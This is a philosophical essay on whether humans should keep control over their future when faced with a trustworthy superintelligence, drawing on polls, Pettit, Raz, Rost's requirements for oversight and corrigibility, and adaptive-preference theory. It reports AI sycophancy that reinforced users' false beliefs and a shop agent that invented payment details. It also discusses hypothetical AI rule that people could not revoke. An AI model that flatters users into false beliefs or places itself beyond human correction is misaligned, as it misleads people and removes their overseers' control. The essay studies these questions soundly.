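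### What polls and AI companies say about control

Opinion polls ask far more people, but their questions seldom separate distrust from a terminal wish. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Wheeler and colleagues cite, half of American adults said they were "more concerned than excited" about AI in everyday life. Most also wanted more say over its use in their own lives. A person could give these answers without any opinion about who should decide humanity's future, because they feared errors, disliked AI companies, or wanted to run their own life whatever the results.

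A question about superintelligence can be just as ambiguous. If a pollster asks whether developers should wait until superintelligence is "safe and controllable", someone worried only about accidents can say yes, and so can someone who wants humans to govern forever. The word "controllable" could itself mean that the AI won't cause a disaster or that people can overrule it.

A better poll would ask who should make major decisions if independent experts had established that an AI would make them as well as humans and never abuse its power. It would then ask the same question about a small group of equally reliable humans. People who accepted the humans but rejected the AI would care which beings decide, while those who rejected both would probably want a broader say. Many respondents would not believe the experts, so the poll should also ask whether they accepted the premise. Deliberative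 polls give people more time to consider such a premise, and a later section discusses their results.

People can reasonably doubt the premise today. Wheeler and colleagues mention an AI agent that ran a small shop for a month, invented payment details, sold goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. They also cite research in which training models to be warmer made them less reliable and more prone to flattery. Better systems may not share these failures, but the failures give people reason to want human control now, whether or not they value it for its own sake.

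Anthropic gives a reason of this kind in the constitution it published in January 2026 for its Claude models. It wants the models not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the present period of AI development, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This argument weakens as people get better at checking a model's values. If they could verify that a model's values were good, the argument would no longer justify the same oversight, although other reasons might.

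OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, has listed human agency as a value separate from minimizing harm since October 2026. A commitment to human agency could remain even if no one doubted an AI's reliability. But the listing doesn't establish that OpenAI values agency for its own sake, since a company might include it because people who make their own decisions usually get better results. It also leaves open whether agency means running one's own life or deciding humanity's future together. The Model Spec isn't evidence of what the public would want on reflection.

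### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives a reason to object to AI rule that doesn't seem to depend on bad results. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them, a kind of freedom he calls non-domination. A slave with a kindly master may do as they please every day and still be unfree, because they act only with the master's permission. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her in almost everything but could legally stop whenever he liked.

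Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that a master's power reduces freedom only by making interference more likely. Even a kind master might change his mind, and the slave may have to flatter him to prevent it. On this view, the complaint is only about risk, and people would have no complaint against a superintelligence that was certain to stay benevolent.

One way to test this reply is to compare equal risks with and without a master. Suppose a woman's landlord has a one-in-a-million chance each year of evicting her on a whim, and a storm has the same chance of destroying her home. Many people would resent the landlord's power in a way that they wouldn't resent the weather, even though the expected harm is equal. If that reaction survives reflection, non-domination is a ground for objecting to AI rule in addition to the risk of harm. This argument assumes that the AI is an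 agent with a will of its own, because an AI that worked more like the weather could be dangerous without being a master.

Certainty that the AI will stay benevolent also doesn't remove the whole complaint. Nora's husband mostly leaves her alone, but in the matched-outcomes case the AI decides what to do with the galaxies, and people have no control over how it decides. Pettit would object to that even if every decision were good.

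But his objection applies to human rulers as well as AI. He accepts that a government can have great power without dominating its citizens if they share control over it. By the same standard, a human emperor whom nobody could remove would dominate people however wise he was. An AI need not dominate anyone if people could overrule or dismiss it. But, as with a reversible handoff, people who could dismiss a superintelligence only with its consent would still be in Nora's position.

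Non-domination and self-authorship can also each exist without the other. If an AI settled the course of the next billion years and then permanently switched itself off, humans would have no master, but they would not have chosen their future. If humans instead chose everything for themselves while an alien fleet watched, able to stop them at any time but never interfering, they would have authored their own future but, on Pettit's view, would still not be free. Someone who cared only about non-domination would therefore have a lasting objection to the fleet, even if they trusted it completely, but would have no reason to want the AI's decisions undone once it had switched itself off.

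## Whether everyday reliance on experts and institutions contradicts the wish

Someone who would object even to a perfectly benevolent AI ruler probably lets other people make important decisions for them regularly. Passengers let pilots fly them through storms, and voters let representatives write laws that hardly any of them will read. Few of these people feel that this takes away their authorship. A critic can therefore argue that the wish for self-authorship is inconsistent. If people don't mind when a better judge decides for them, and a trustworthy superintelligence would be the best judge, then objecting to its rule looks like prejudice against machines.

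The argument works only if the superintelligence would meet the conditions on which people accept other experts. To identify those conditions, it helps to ask who sets the goal, who can review the decisions or take back the power, how far anyone can check the expert's reasoning, and what people still decide for themselves.

### A surgeon, a central bank and a constitutional court

A woman with a painful hip asks a surgeon to replace the joint. She sets the goal of walking without pain, and the surgeon chooses the technique. She can get a second opinion, cancel any time before the anesthetic takes effect, and sue afterwards if the surgeon was careless. She probably can't follow the surgeon's reasoning, but another surgeon can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) points out that a doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something, whereas a political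 authority's directive gives people a reason to act. The woman still decides whether to have the operation and how to live the rest of her life.

Courts have enforced this limit against surgeons. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a Minnesota woman had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on that one. The state's supreme court held that operating without her consent was battery, even though he did it skillfully.

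Central banks make decisions for whole countries. The British government sets an inflation target, now 2 percent, and the Bank of England chooses interest rates to meet it. Elected politicians still decide taxes and spending. Parliament gave the bank its independence through an ordinary law, which it could repeal. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that oversight of this kind works because legislators, helped by their own economists, can tell whether a bank is meeting its target, question its officials and replace its leaders. The European Central Bank is harder to control because EU treaties guarantee its independence, and every member state would have to agree to change them.

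A constitutional court can strike down laws that most voters support. The framers set the constitution's goals, but often in words as vague as "liberty", so the judges settle much of what the goals are. They publish their reasons and dissents, which any lawyer can criticize. Voters can overrule the court by amending the constitution, though this may take a long time. The US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and the Sixteenth Amendment reversed that decision only in 1913. The court also can't start a case, raise money or command an army.

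Even with these limits, some people do feel robbed. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that where legislatures work reasonably well, letting judges overrule them on questions of rights denies citizens an equal say. So the critic's claim that people don't mind is weakest for courts, the example of the three that most resembles rule by a superintelligence.

### The same questions about a superintelligence

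| | Surgeon, central bank and court | Superintelligence that makes most large decisions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The patient, the government or the constitution's authors, though judges interpret it | The AI, on most large questions | Of kind, unless people set the AI's goals |
| Who can review or revoke | Patients, legislators and voters, whether or not the expert agrees | People, if the AI lets them | Of kind |
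| Who can check the reasoning | Other surgeons, economists and lawyers | Perhaps only other AIs | Of degree for one person, of kind for humanity |
| What people keep | Nearly everything else | Their private lives and smaller public matters | Of degree |

Some human can always check a surgeon's reasoning, even though the woman with the painful hip might find it just as mysterious as a superintelligence's. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it.

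The differences in the table defend self-authorship better than the fact that surgeons, bankers and judges are human. Humanity does give up nothing by relying on other humans, but a defense on that ground invites the reply that favoring one's own species is exactly the prejudice in question. The differences in the table avoid this reply because they would count equally against a council of human geniuses whom nobody could instruct, understand or dismiss.

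Differences of degree can add up to the loss of self-government, even if no single step ends it. A country might hand an AI control of interest rates, then taxes, then defense, voting freely each time because the last transfer went well. Rost describes this process and two others that would have the same effect. An AI might exceed its powers in a crisis and win approval afterwards, or it might expand into neighboring subjects because the boundaries between them are unclear.

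People's sense of control seems to vary with some of these differences. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants came to see their government as unable to function without AI, and others came to see its decisions as hard to scrutinize. Both perceptions went with lower trust and a stronger sense of lost control.

### Rost's test of unelected institutions

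Rost, who runs an organization that studies the governance of advanced AI, makes a more systematic comparison. He proposes six requirements for an institution with power over people:

- **Legitimacy:** it has a defensible right to rule, beyond being good at it.
- **Accountability:** it has to explain itself and can face penalties.
- **Corrigibility:** people can correct it or shut it down.
- **Non-domination:** people can effectively contest what it does.
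- **Subsidiarity:** it handles only what lower levels of government cannot.
- **Resilience:** its failure would not bring down everything else.

Rost first tests each requirement on an existing institution. For subsidiarity, he uses the European Union's "yellow card", which lets national parliaments object that a proposed law should be left to them. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposed law on collective action, and the European Commission withdrew it. But the Commission was free to keep the proposal, and the reason it gave for the withdrawal was a lack of political support.

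Rost then considers a superintelligence that has powers in only one area and at least tries to do its job. Humans can legally suspend it and must periodically reauthorize it. It still fails four of the six requirements, for reasons that go beyond present technology. Better design, such as having several AIs check one another, might fix the failures in subsidiarity and resilience. Rost thinks fixing the failures in legitimacy and non-domination requires new political theory, because existing theories assume that people can follow their rulers' reasons and recognize an arbitrary decision.

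His most useful observation is that with a superintelligence, the safeguards would weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to judge its work. A central bank that explains itself badly, by contrast, may still have to answer legislators' questions, and its governor may still lose the job.

Rost considers the objection that requirements drawn from democratic theory were bound to count against a mind that humans can't understand. He replies that the requirements aren't rigged, because they give mixed results for human institutions. This only partly answers the objection, because he tests each institution against only one of the six requirements. Failing any one is supposed to rule a proposal out, and he admits that no real institution meets all six perfectly, so a central bank might fail the full test too. Rost also leaves out the intrinsic value of taking part in government,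 so his results don't establish whether anyone should want self-authorship for its own sake.

### Raz's exception

In Joseph Raz's theory, authority depends on two conditions. Obeying must help people act on the reasons they already have, which seems to favor the critic. But *The Problem of Authority* (Raz 2006) adds that the matter must also be one where it is better to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself.

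*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) illustrates the conditions with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who wants a well-run club and doesn't care about toys has reason to obey. If deciding about the marina were an important exercise of another member's autonomy, the board might have no authority over that member on this matter, even if it decided better than the member would.

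The exception rests on Raz's view, quoted in *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017), that autonomous people are "part creators of their own moral world". By taking on projects and relationships, people partly determine what is valuable for them. A careers adviser may know which job would suit a man best, but some of the man's reasons for staying in a job will come from having committed to it.

Deciding what to do with the galaxies looks more like choosing a career than managing a marina. Space may have several good uses, and people's reasons to pursue one of them may come partly from having chosen it. If so, an AI can't simply determine which use fits people's reasons, because some of those reasons won't exist until they choose.

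On the other hand, Raz's exception protects the autonomy of individuals. They could have plenty of it in the AI-run future, and each would have only a tiny share in a choice made by humanity. Raz himself defended democracy largely as a way to reach sound decisions. Extending the exception to humanity requires something like the shared project that Stilz attributes to citizens, and humanity may not have one. People also differ in how much they care about deciding. Raz can allow an authority to bind one person and not another, but nobody can settle the future of the galaxies separately for each person.

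Raz concedes that deciding well and deciding for oneself may be impossible to compare, in which case "whether one is then subject to authority is undetermined". Placani considers this a serious weakness, because people are supposed to be able to know which authorities are legitimate. Raz's concession also weakens the charge of inconsistency, because his theory allows a person to consistently obey a surgeon and reject an AI's plan for the galaxies, though it doesn't prove the rejection right.

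### Ulysses and the handoff that nobody can undo

Kirby also quotes Raz's view that people who follow an authority still rely on themselves, since their own judgment led them to recognize it. If so, even a permanent handoff might be an act of authorship. Supporters of such a handoff can cite Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release.

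The voyage was still Ulysses's own while he was tied to the mast, because he had chosen the destination, he knew what he would beg for and why the crew should ignore it, and they untied him once the danger had passed. Similarly, politicians know that they will be tempted to boost the economy now even though this causes inflation later, so they give control of interest rates to an independent central bank. The Roman Republic gave dictators full power in emergencies, but for no more than six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. In Rost's example, Cincinnatus resigned sixteen days after his appointment in 458 BC.

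A permanent handoff would let the AI choose where humanity ends up, and most of the people it bound would be born later and would never have agreed to it. The philosopher John Locke thought nobody could authorize a government to "destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects. A benevolent AI would do none of these things, but John Stuart Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery, in *On Liberty* (1859), is about permanence as well as cruelty. Mill argued that we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and that choosing to become a slave ends that freedom.

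Detailed instructions could make an irrevocable delegation more like authorship. If people ordered an AI to keep every other galaxy wild forever, they would have decided much of the future. But they would also have locked in their present values, and Bentham's Bulldog wants a handoff to prevent that. If they told the AI to do whatever was best, they would avoid locking in their values, but their only decision about the future would be to leave it to the AI.

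Some permanent commitments are easier to defend. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. This takes one option away from future voters to protect their power to choose among the rest.

### How much say people want

The political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse conclude in *Stealth Democracy* that the last thing most Americans want is more involvement in political decisions. People want democratic procedures to exist but stay out of sight, like a stealth bomber. *The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy* (Theiss-Morse, 2002) describes a 1998 survey in which nearly a third of respondents agreed that government would run better if successful business people made the decisions. A similar share said the same of unelected, independent experts, and nearly half agreed with at least one statement.

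According to Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, people mainly dislike decision-makers who profit at their expense. A trustworthy superintelligence would have no such motive, so it might suit their respondents well. But the same people want to be able to make government answer to them on the rare occasions when they care enough to get involved, and permanently handing decisions to a superintelligence would remove that power.

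Theiss-Morse also attributes the preference partly to people overestimating how much they agree. In the survey, 80 percent of respondents believed that Americans broadly agreed on the country's most important problem, yet only 6.5 percent named the most common answer, crime. People who think everyone has the same goals tend to see government as a matter of management. If they learned how much they disagree, they might be less willing to leave decisions to experts, so the preference for stealth democracy may be unstable under reflection. But they might also conclude that they need an impartial AI to settle their disagreements.

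More recent American opinion seems different. In December 2025, YouGov found that 61 percent agreed that the people, not experts or elites, should make most political decisions. The word "elites" may have encouraged some respondents to agree.

### Polls on replacing politicians with AI

IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports a 2019 survey of eight countries. Two years later, IE University announced that 51 percent of Europeans and 31 percent of Britons supported replacing national legislators with algorithms. According to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021), researchers questioned 2,769 people in 11 countries, and 69 percent of Britons, 56 percent of the Dutch and 54 percent of Germans opposed the idea.

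The survey question was milder than the headlines suggested. According to Pérez-Ortiz's *Will AI replace policymakers?*, respondents considered reducing the number of legislators and giving those seats to an algorithm that would use their data to maximize their interests. Someone could agree because they wanted fewer politicians, and humans could still hold most of the seats. The British figures also add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for undecided respondents.

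Newer surveys distinguish believing that AI would make better decisions from wanting it to make them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that in 2025, 37 percent of people surveyed across many countries thought AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. The project's ninth survey round, of 1,103 people in 69 countries, found almost the same share, 36.6 percent. But when these respondents were asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 percent wanted an AI to decide for them, 8.4 percent wanted a human to, and 49.7 percent wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided themselves.

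The same survey asked about something close to the matched-outcomes case. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 percent of participants said it should never set the rules everyone lives under. Some may have doubted the assumption, and an accurate AI could still be untrustworthy. The participants were mostly under 35, urban and used to the internet, so they don't represent their countries. A widely shared reason for wanting humans to decide was that the decisions affect humans and not the AI. That reason would not exclude digital minds with interests of their own from deciding.

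Distrust of AI also remains common. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 American adults that ended in April 2026, 23 percent had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to make ethical decisions, while 64 percent had little or none. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that most people in OECD countries are skeptical of government use of AI, although many had no opinion. *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* reports that Germans more committed to liberal democracy are less supportive of AI, but only for its use in high-level politics.

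### What a consistent defender has to give up

Defenders of self-authorship can't claim that people lose something whenever somebody else decides for them, or that most people want to take part in government all the time. They also have to accept AI on the same terms as human experts. If an AI sets interest rates, but a legislature sets the inflation target, can check the results and can dismiss the AI without its permission, then they need a reason other than self-authorship to object, such as distrust.

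Someone who rejects rule by a superintelligence because nobody could overrule it should also object to humans holding that kind of power, whether a constitution leaves later generations no way to change course or a few company executives settle humanity's future by themselves.

The remaining demand is that people choose the main goals and keep the power to take decisions back. This allows a great deal of delegation, but it could still mean giving up benefits. If humans could never take power back from a superintelligence against its will, a consistent defender of the wish would have to refuse to give it that power, even if it would have used the power well.

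## What people would want after being served by AI for a long time

Even if people keep the power to take decisions back from an AI, their descendants may never want to use it. Suppose a trustworthy AI has made humanity's large decisions for ten generations. Everyone is healthy and has plenty to do, and people see parliamentary fights over budgets much as people today see dueling. A critic of self-authorship could take this as proof that the wish was parochial, because people lost it once they knew the alternative. A defender could reply that there was nothing wrong with the wish and that people lost it through centuries of comfort. Both expect people to be content, so that contentment can't show which of them is right.

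### Contentment and adaptation

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) as a model for adaptive preferences, which people form to suit the options they have. The economist Amartya Sen cites a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were generally more deprived than widowers, but only 2.5 percent of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with almost half of the widowers. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum met badly nourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had not thought of themselves as malnourished until a government program taught them about nutrition.

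People also lose desires for good reasons, as when a child who wanted to drive trains grows up and finds something better. Elster's work suggests three ways to tell learning from adaptation.

One way to tell whether people have adapted to their circumstances or learned from them is to reverse the circumstances. Someone who prefers the country while living there and the city after moving is probably adapting, but someone who has lived in both and prefers the city from either place has probably learned something. If people served by AI governed themselves for a century and came to love it, then came to love being served again when the AI took over, we could learn little from either preference.

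Another way to judge the change is to look at how it came about. The fox in the fable doesn't know why it finds the grapes unappealing, whereas a monk who trains himself to want less knows what he is doing. The indifference of people long served by AI would be more credible if they knew how it arose and still approved of it.

The last test is whether people could have chosen otherwise. Elster argues that if a person is free to do something and free not to, necessity cannot have shaped their wanting to do it. So people's contentment under an AI would be more convincing if the AI offered every year to return control. But the offer would have to be real, and after ten generations there might be nobody who knew how to run society without the AI.

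Nussbaum herself instead compares people's lives with a list of things that every human life needs, including control over one's political environment. By that standard, the people served by AI are deprived regardless of how they feel, but the critic denies that control over humanity's future belongs on the list.

Present people don't do well on these tests either. Humans have always had to govern themselves because no trustworthy AI was available, and people tend to find value in what they cannot avoid, as many have in hard labor and in death. On Elster's test of freedom, our attachment to self-authorship is more suspect than the contentment of people who turn down control every year. Elster also describes the opposite of sour grapes, in which people want something more because it is out of reach. Some of today's desire for control may come from feeling that we are about to lose it.

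### Choosing a life nobody has lived

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt that carefully imagining a life served by AI would show us what people would want after living it. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) begins with Dracula offering to make you a vampire. Your friends who have accepted are delighted, and they tell you that you can't understand being a vampire until you become one.

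Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and also changes what they care about. Her example of the first change, which Arvan retells in *Transformative Experiences*, is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who sees color after spending her whole life in a black-and-white room. Paul's main real-life example of both changes together is having a first child.

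The vampires' testimony is hard to use because the bite may have changed what they want. Enthusiastic reports from the first communities to let an AI run everything would have the same problem. There also might not be a single moment of choice at which to be careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* observes that people can fall in love through steps that are not transformative by themselves, such as having coffee and then dinner. A society could come to depend on an AI in the same way.

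Some philosophers think people can know more about an experience beforehand than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood, and Amy Kind argues that someone with a good imagination can build on babysitting to imagine being a parent. Retirement, inherited wealth, or a childhood with attentive parents likewise gives people some idea of what being served is like. Sarah Moss is more cautious. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know that her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous is a half. Retired people and heirs may similarly be a poor guide to a humanity in which nobody governs.

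In *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, Bykvist (2015) reports Paul's view that such a choice can be rational if the person values discovering what the new life is like, whether it turns out good or bad. That might justify one curious person in trying life under AI. It is a weaker reason for a permanent handoff, because later generations would be born into the new life and have nothing to compare it with.

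Paul's problem also depends on people choosing a future by what it would be like to live in it. A person can refuse a job at a corrupt company without knowing what the office is like. Similarly, someone who objects to an AI deciding humanity's future may not need to know how life under it would feel. It is harder for them to dismiss the other half of Paul's account, that the people who lived that life would stop caring about the objection.

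### Weighing present people against later ones

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes a way to choose when one's values will change. He had wondered for years whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he wanted. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. Each self rates the life that would result from an option, and the person takes a weighted average of the ratings, using their present beliefs about what is likely to happen.

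His example is Aneri, who could become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5. Police work tends to make people value conformity, so as an officer she would rate it at 10, while conservation would not change her values. If she ignores her past and gives her present self a weight of α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α), which exceeds conservation's 5 when α is less than 5/7.

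Suppose we apply the same method to generations. Past and present people value self-authorship, and people who grow up under AI do not.

| | Past people's rating | Present people's rating | Rating by later people who live in that future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run future | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| AI-run future | 2 | 2 | 9 |

If later people have a total weight of *w*, the human-run future scores 6 and the AI-run future scores 2(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 2 + 7*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 4/7, or about 57 percent. If past, present and later people each have a third of the weight, the AI-run future scores about 4.3, so humans should keep control. If later people have 60 percent of the weight, it scores 6.2, and humans should hand control over.

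The result changes if later people would value either future equally once they lived in it. If the 9 in the table becomes a 6, the AI-run future scores 2 + 4*w*, which is below 6 unless later people have all the weight. This is closer to the matched-outcomes case, and the present preference for human control breaks the tie.

The fact that the served people would be glad of the handoff makes no difference here. Pettigrew argues that "I'll be glad I did it" is a bad reason for a choice, because people may be equally glad whichever option they take. He imagines a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and another that makes you hate sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less. You would prefer the ice cream after either pill, but you would do better to take the first pill and get sorbet than to take the second and get ice cream, because what matters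 is how much you like what you get. So we should compare how much served people would value being served with how much self-governing people would value governing themselves.

The best choice then depends on how much weight a person's past, present and future selves each get. Suppose a woman rates her oppressive society at 2. She could reform it into one she would always rate at 6, or train herself to like the oppression so much that she would later rate it at 15. Adapting scores (2 + 2 + 15)/3 ≈ 6.3 and reform scores 6, so equal weights favor adapting. Pettigrew finds such advice monstrous. He suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are far from one's present values, at least on the matters the decision concerns.

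This would let present people discount their contented descendants, but it would also have let an eighteenth-century slaveholder discount descendants who opposed slavery. Pettigrew's theory is also about the selves of one person. Later generations are other people, and we can't count them for less merely because they disagree with us. If everyone counts equally and most people live in the future, *w* is close to 1, and the AI-run future comes out ahead, given the numbers in the table.

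The ratings also have to be on a common scale, which is hard to arrange. One simple rule scores everybody's worst imaginable outcome as 0 and their best as 1. Pettigrew rejects it because a man could then get more value from a lemon ice cream just by imagining worse disasters. Under this rule, people who couldn't imagine anything better than being served would rate their lives a perfect 1 for that reason alone.

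People today might try to protect the wish by telling the AI to return control after 300 years, whatever their descendants want. Pettigrew discusses a similar case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian socialist arranges to give his future estates to the peasants, and makes his wife promise not to cancel the gift even if he later asks her to. Later he loses his ideals and does ask. Parfit thinks she should refuse. But the peasants still want the land, whereas perhaps nobody alive after 300 years would want the AI to return control.

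### Attachment to the existing arrangement

A simpler explanation of the wish is that people like things as they are. Philosophers have studied this possibility most closely in the case of Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, believing they were real. Most people say they would not plug in, and Nozick concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel.

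In a 2010 experiment, Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's case by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave. When the story gave no details of their real lives, 46 percent wanted to stay. The share was 87 percent if they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50 percent if they were really rich artists in Monaco. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still takes the reversed case as evidence that status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, helps explain why people refuse to enter Nozick's machine.

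Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also thinks status quo bias is the best explanation. He asked people to choose between an experience machine and reality for a stranger who had unknowingly spent about half his life in the machine, so neither option would keep things as they were. The share who chose the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's version.

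These results don't show that nobody cares about reality. If the students had cared only about keeping the life they knew, nearly all of them would have stayed in the machine, even when offered a fortune in Monaco. Leaving the machine also means losing everyone you know, and it's reasonable to mind that. People may also put a stranger's pleasure ahead of ideals they would follow in their own lives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses another objection, that expert judgments about such cases deserve more trust than those of ordinary respondents.

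Outside philosophy, people can have a very strong preference for the arrangement they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 percent preferred to keep it, and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one.

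Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to people who oppose changing something in one direction. If they also oppose changing it in the other direction, they have to explain why the present level is best. For example, someone who thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent should consider whether it would be good to make them less intelligent. They can answer by pointing to the drawbacks or risks of change, among other reasons, but if they have no such reason, we should suspect status quo bias.

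For self-authorship, we can ask how much the future should depend on deliberate human choices. Much of it now depends on accidents, markets and disease. Anyone who opposes both a handoff and more deliberate control than people have now should explain what is so good about the present amount. But many defenders of self-authorship want humanity to have more control over its course, so they pass this test. Bostrom and Ord think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass in a similar way, because he opposes genetic enhancement and also seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children.

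The reversal test is weaker here than it is for intelligence. Bostrom and Ord mostly set aside the view that a situation's value depends on how it came about, which is close to what defenders of self-authorship believe. They also note that the test is less decisive about very large changes, and a handoff to AI would be one of the largest in history.

Their double reversal test is more useful. In their example, a poison in the water threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, and people use a permanent enhancement to cancel its effects. When the poison later disappears, it would be absurd to put it back to stop people from becoming cleverer. So the enhancement would presumably have been good even without the poison.

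Suppose an epidemic dulls people's judgment, and they let an AI make the large decisions until they recover. Thirty years later, they have recovered and could decide as competently as the AI. Many people would want the decisions back, much as a king who comes of age expects his regent to step down even if the regent has ruled well. Attachment to the status quo can't explain their wish, because by then the AI's rule is the status quo. They might still be attached to the past, though, since some of them would remember it.

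### A people offered control

We can remove the memories by reversing the matched-outcomes case. Ines lives in the year 2600, and an AI has governed well for four centuries. It now offers to hand the major decisions to human assemblies. Life would be equally good either way, and enough people have trained for the work. Ines and her neighbors vote on whether to accept.

A survey could ask one group to imagine that humans already have control and another to imagine that AI does, then ask both which they would choose. Suppose 80 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second choose human control. If both groups are equally attached to the existing arrangement, about 70 percent would choose human control without that attachment, which shifts 10 percent of people in each direction. But if only 20 percent of the second group choose human control, the average is 50 percent, and the first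 group's apparent preference for human control came entirely from attachment to the existing arrangement.

The survey could also borrow from the experience machine studies. In one version, Ines could learn that her people have had a parliament all along, but that the AI has secretly arranged its votes. If respondents were much more eager to take control in that version, they would be objecting partly to the deception. In another version, respondents could choose who should govern a distant colony where humans and an AI had ruled for equal periods, so that neither arrangement was more familiar.

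The people answering such a survey would still have grown up under human government. The survey could correct for their attachment to the present arrangement but not for the values they learned while living in it, so Ines might answer very differently from someone imagining being her.

The closest real cases are territories that have voted on whether to become more independent. Tokelau, a group of Pacific atolls under New Zealand, voted on self-government in 2006 and 2007. About 60 percent and then 64 percent voted in favor, just short of the two-thirds required. In Bermuda, about three-quarters of voters rejected independence from Britain in 1995. Both places already ran most of their own affairs, and their voters had practical reasons to worry about money and security, so the comparison with AI is imperfect. But the votes suggest that long and fairly mild outside rule does not reliably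 remove or preserve the wish for self-government.

### People who already lean on AI

Some people already let AI make personal decisions for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, the study mostly measured the potential for such harm, which it calls disempowerment potential.

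Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. Some users asked dozens of times what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's words unchanged. Users who handed over moral judgments usually asked for a verdict and rarely disputed it.

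Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than average, and this was true of all three kinds of disempowerment.

Users who appeared to have actually been harmed, by acting on Claude's scripts or moral judgments against their own values, gave approving ratings much less often than average, and many expressed regret. Some who had sent messages that Claude drafted told it "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." But users who had come to believe something false still gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

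Sharma and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate an exchange again weeks or months later. Regret appears in their data only if a user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. Some satisfied users may have changed their minds afterwards, and some who felt regret at once may have stopped regretting it. They cite two randomized trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for well-being. So the users' approval at the time isn't good evidence that relying on AI improved their lives.

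The high ratings could mean that many people like to defer, a possibility Sharma and colleagues mention. They could also mean that people enjoy flattery, since Claude most often encouraged false beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought. Users' regret is just as hard to interpret. Many of the messages led to rejection or a quarrel, and someone whose message won back a partner might never have complained that the words weren't their own.

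The measurements also have weaknesses. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and a Claude model did the classifying. Its classifications were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, which could reflect greater trust in AI, new models, or a change in who left ratings.

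The study does bear on one of Elster's questions, how preferences change. If developers train AI systems to win immediate approval, and people approve of exchanges where they give up their judgment, the systems could teach people to depend on them without anyone intending it. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score responses during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such exchanges. If later generations were content because of AI trained for immediate approval, their contentment would be poor evidence that they had learned something about the value of self-authorship.

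## Whether the wish is found across cultures

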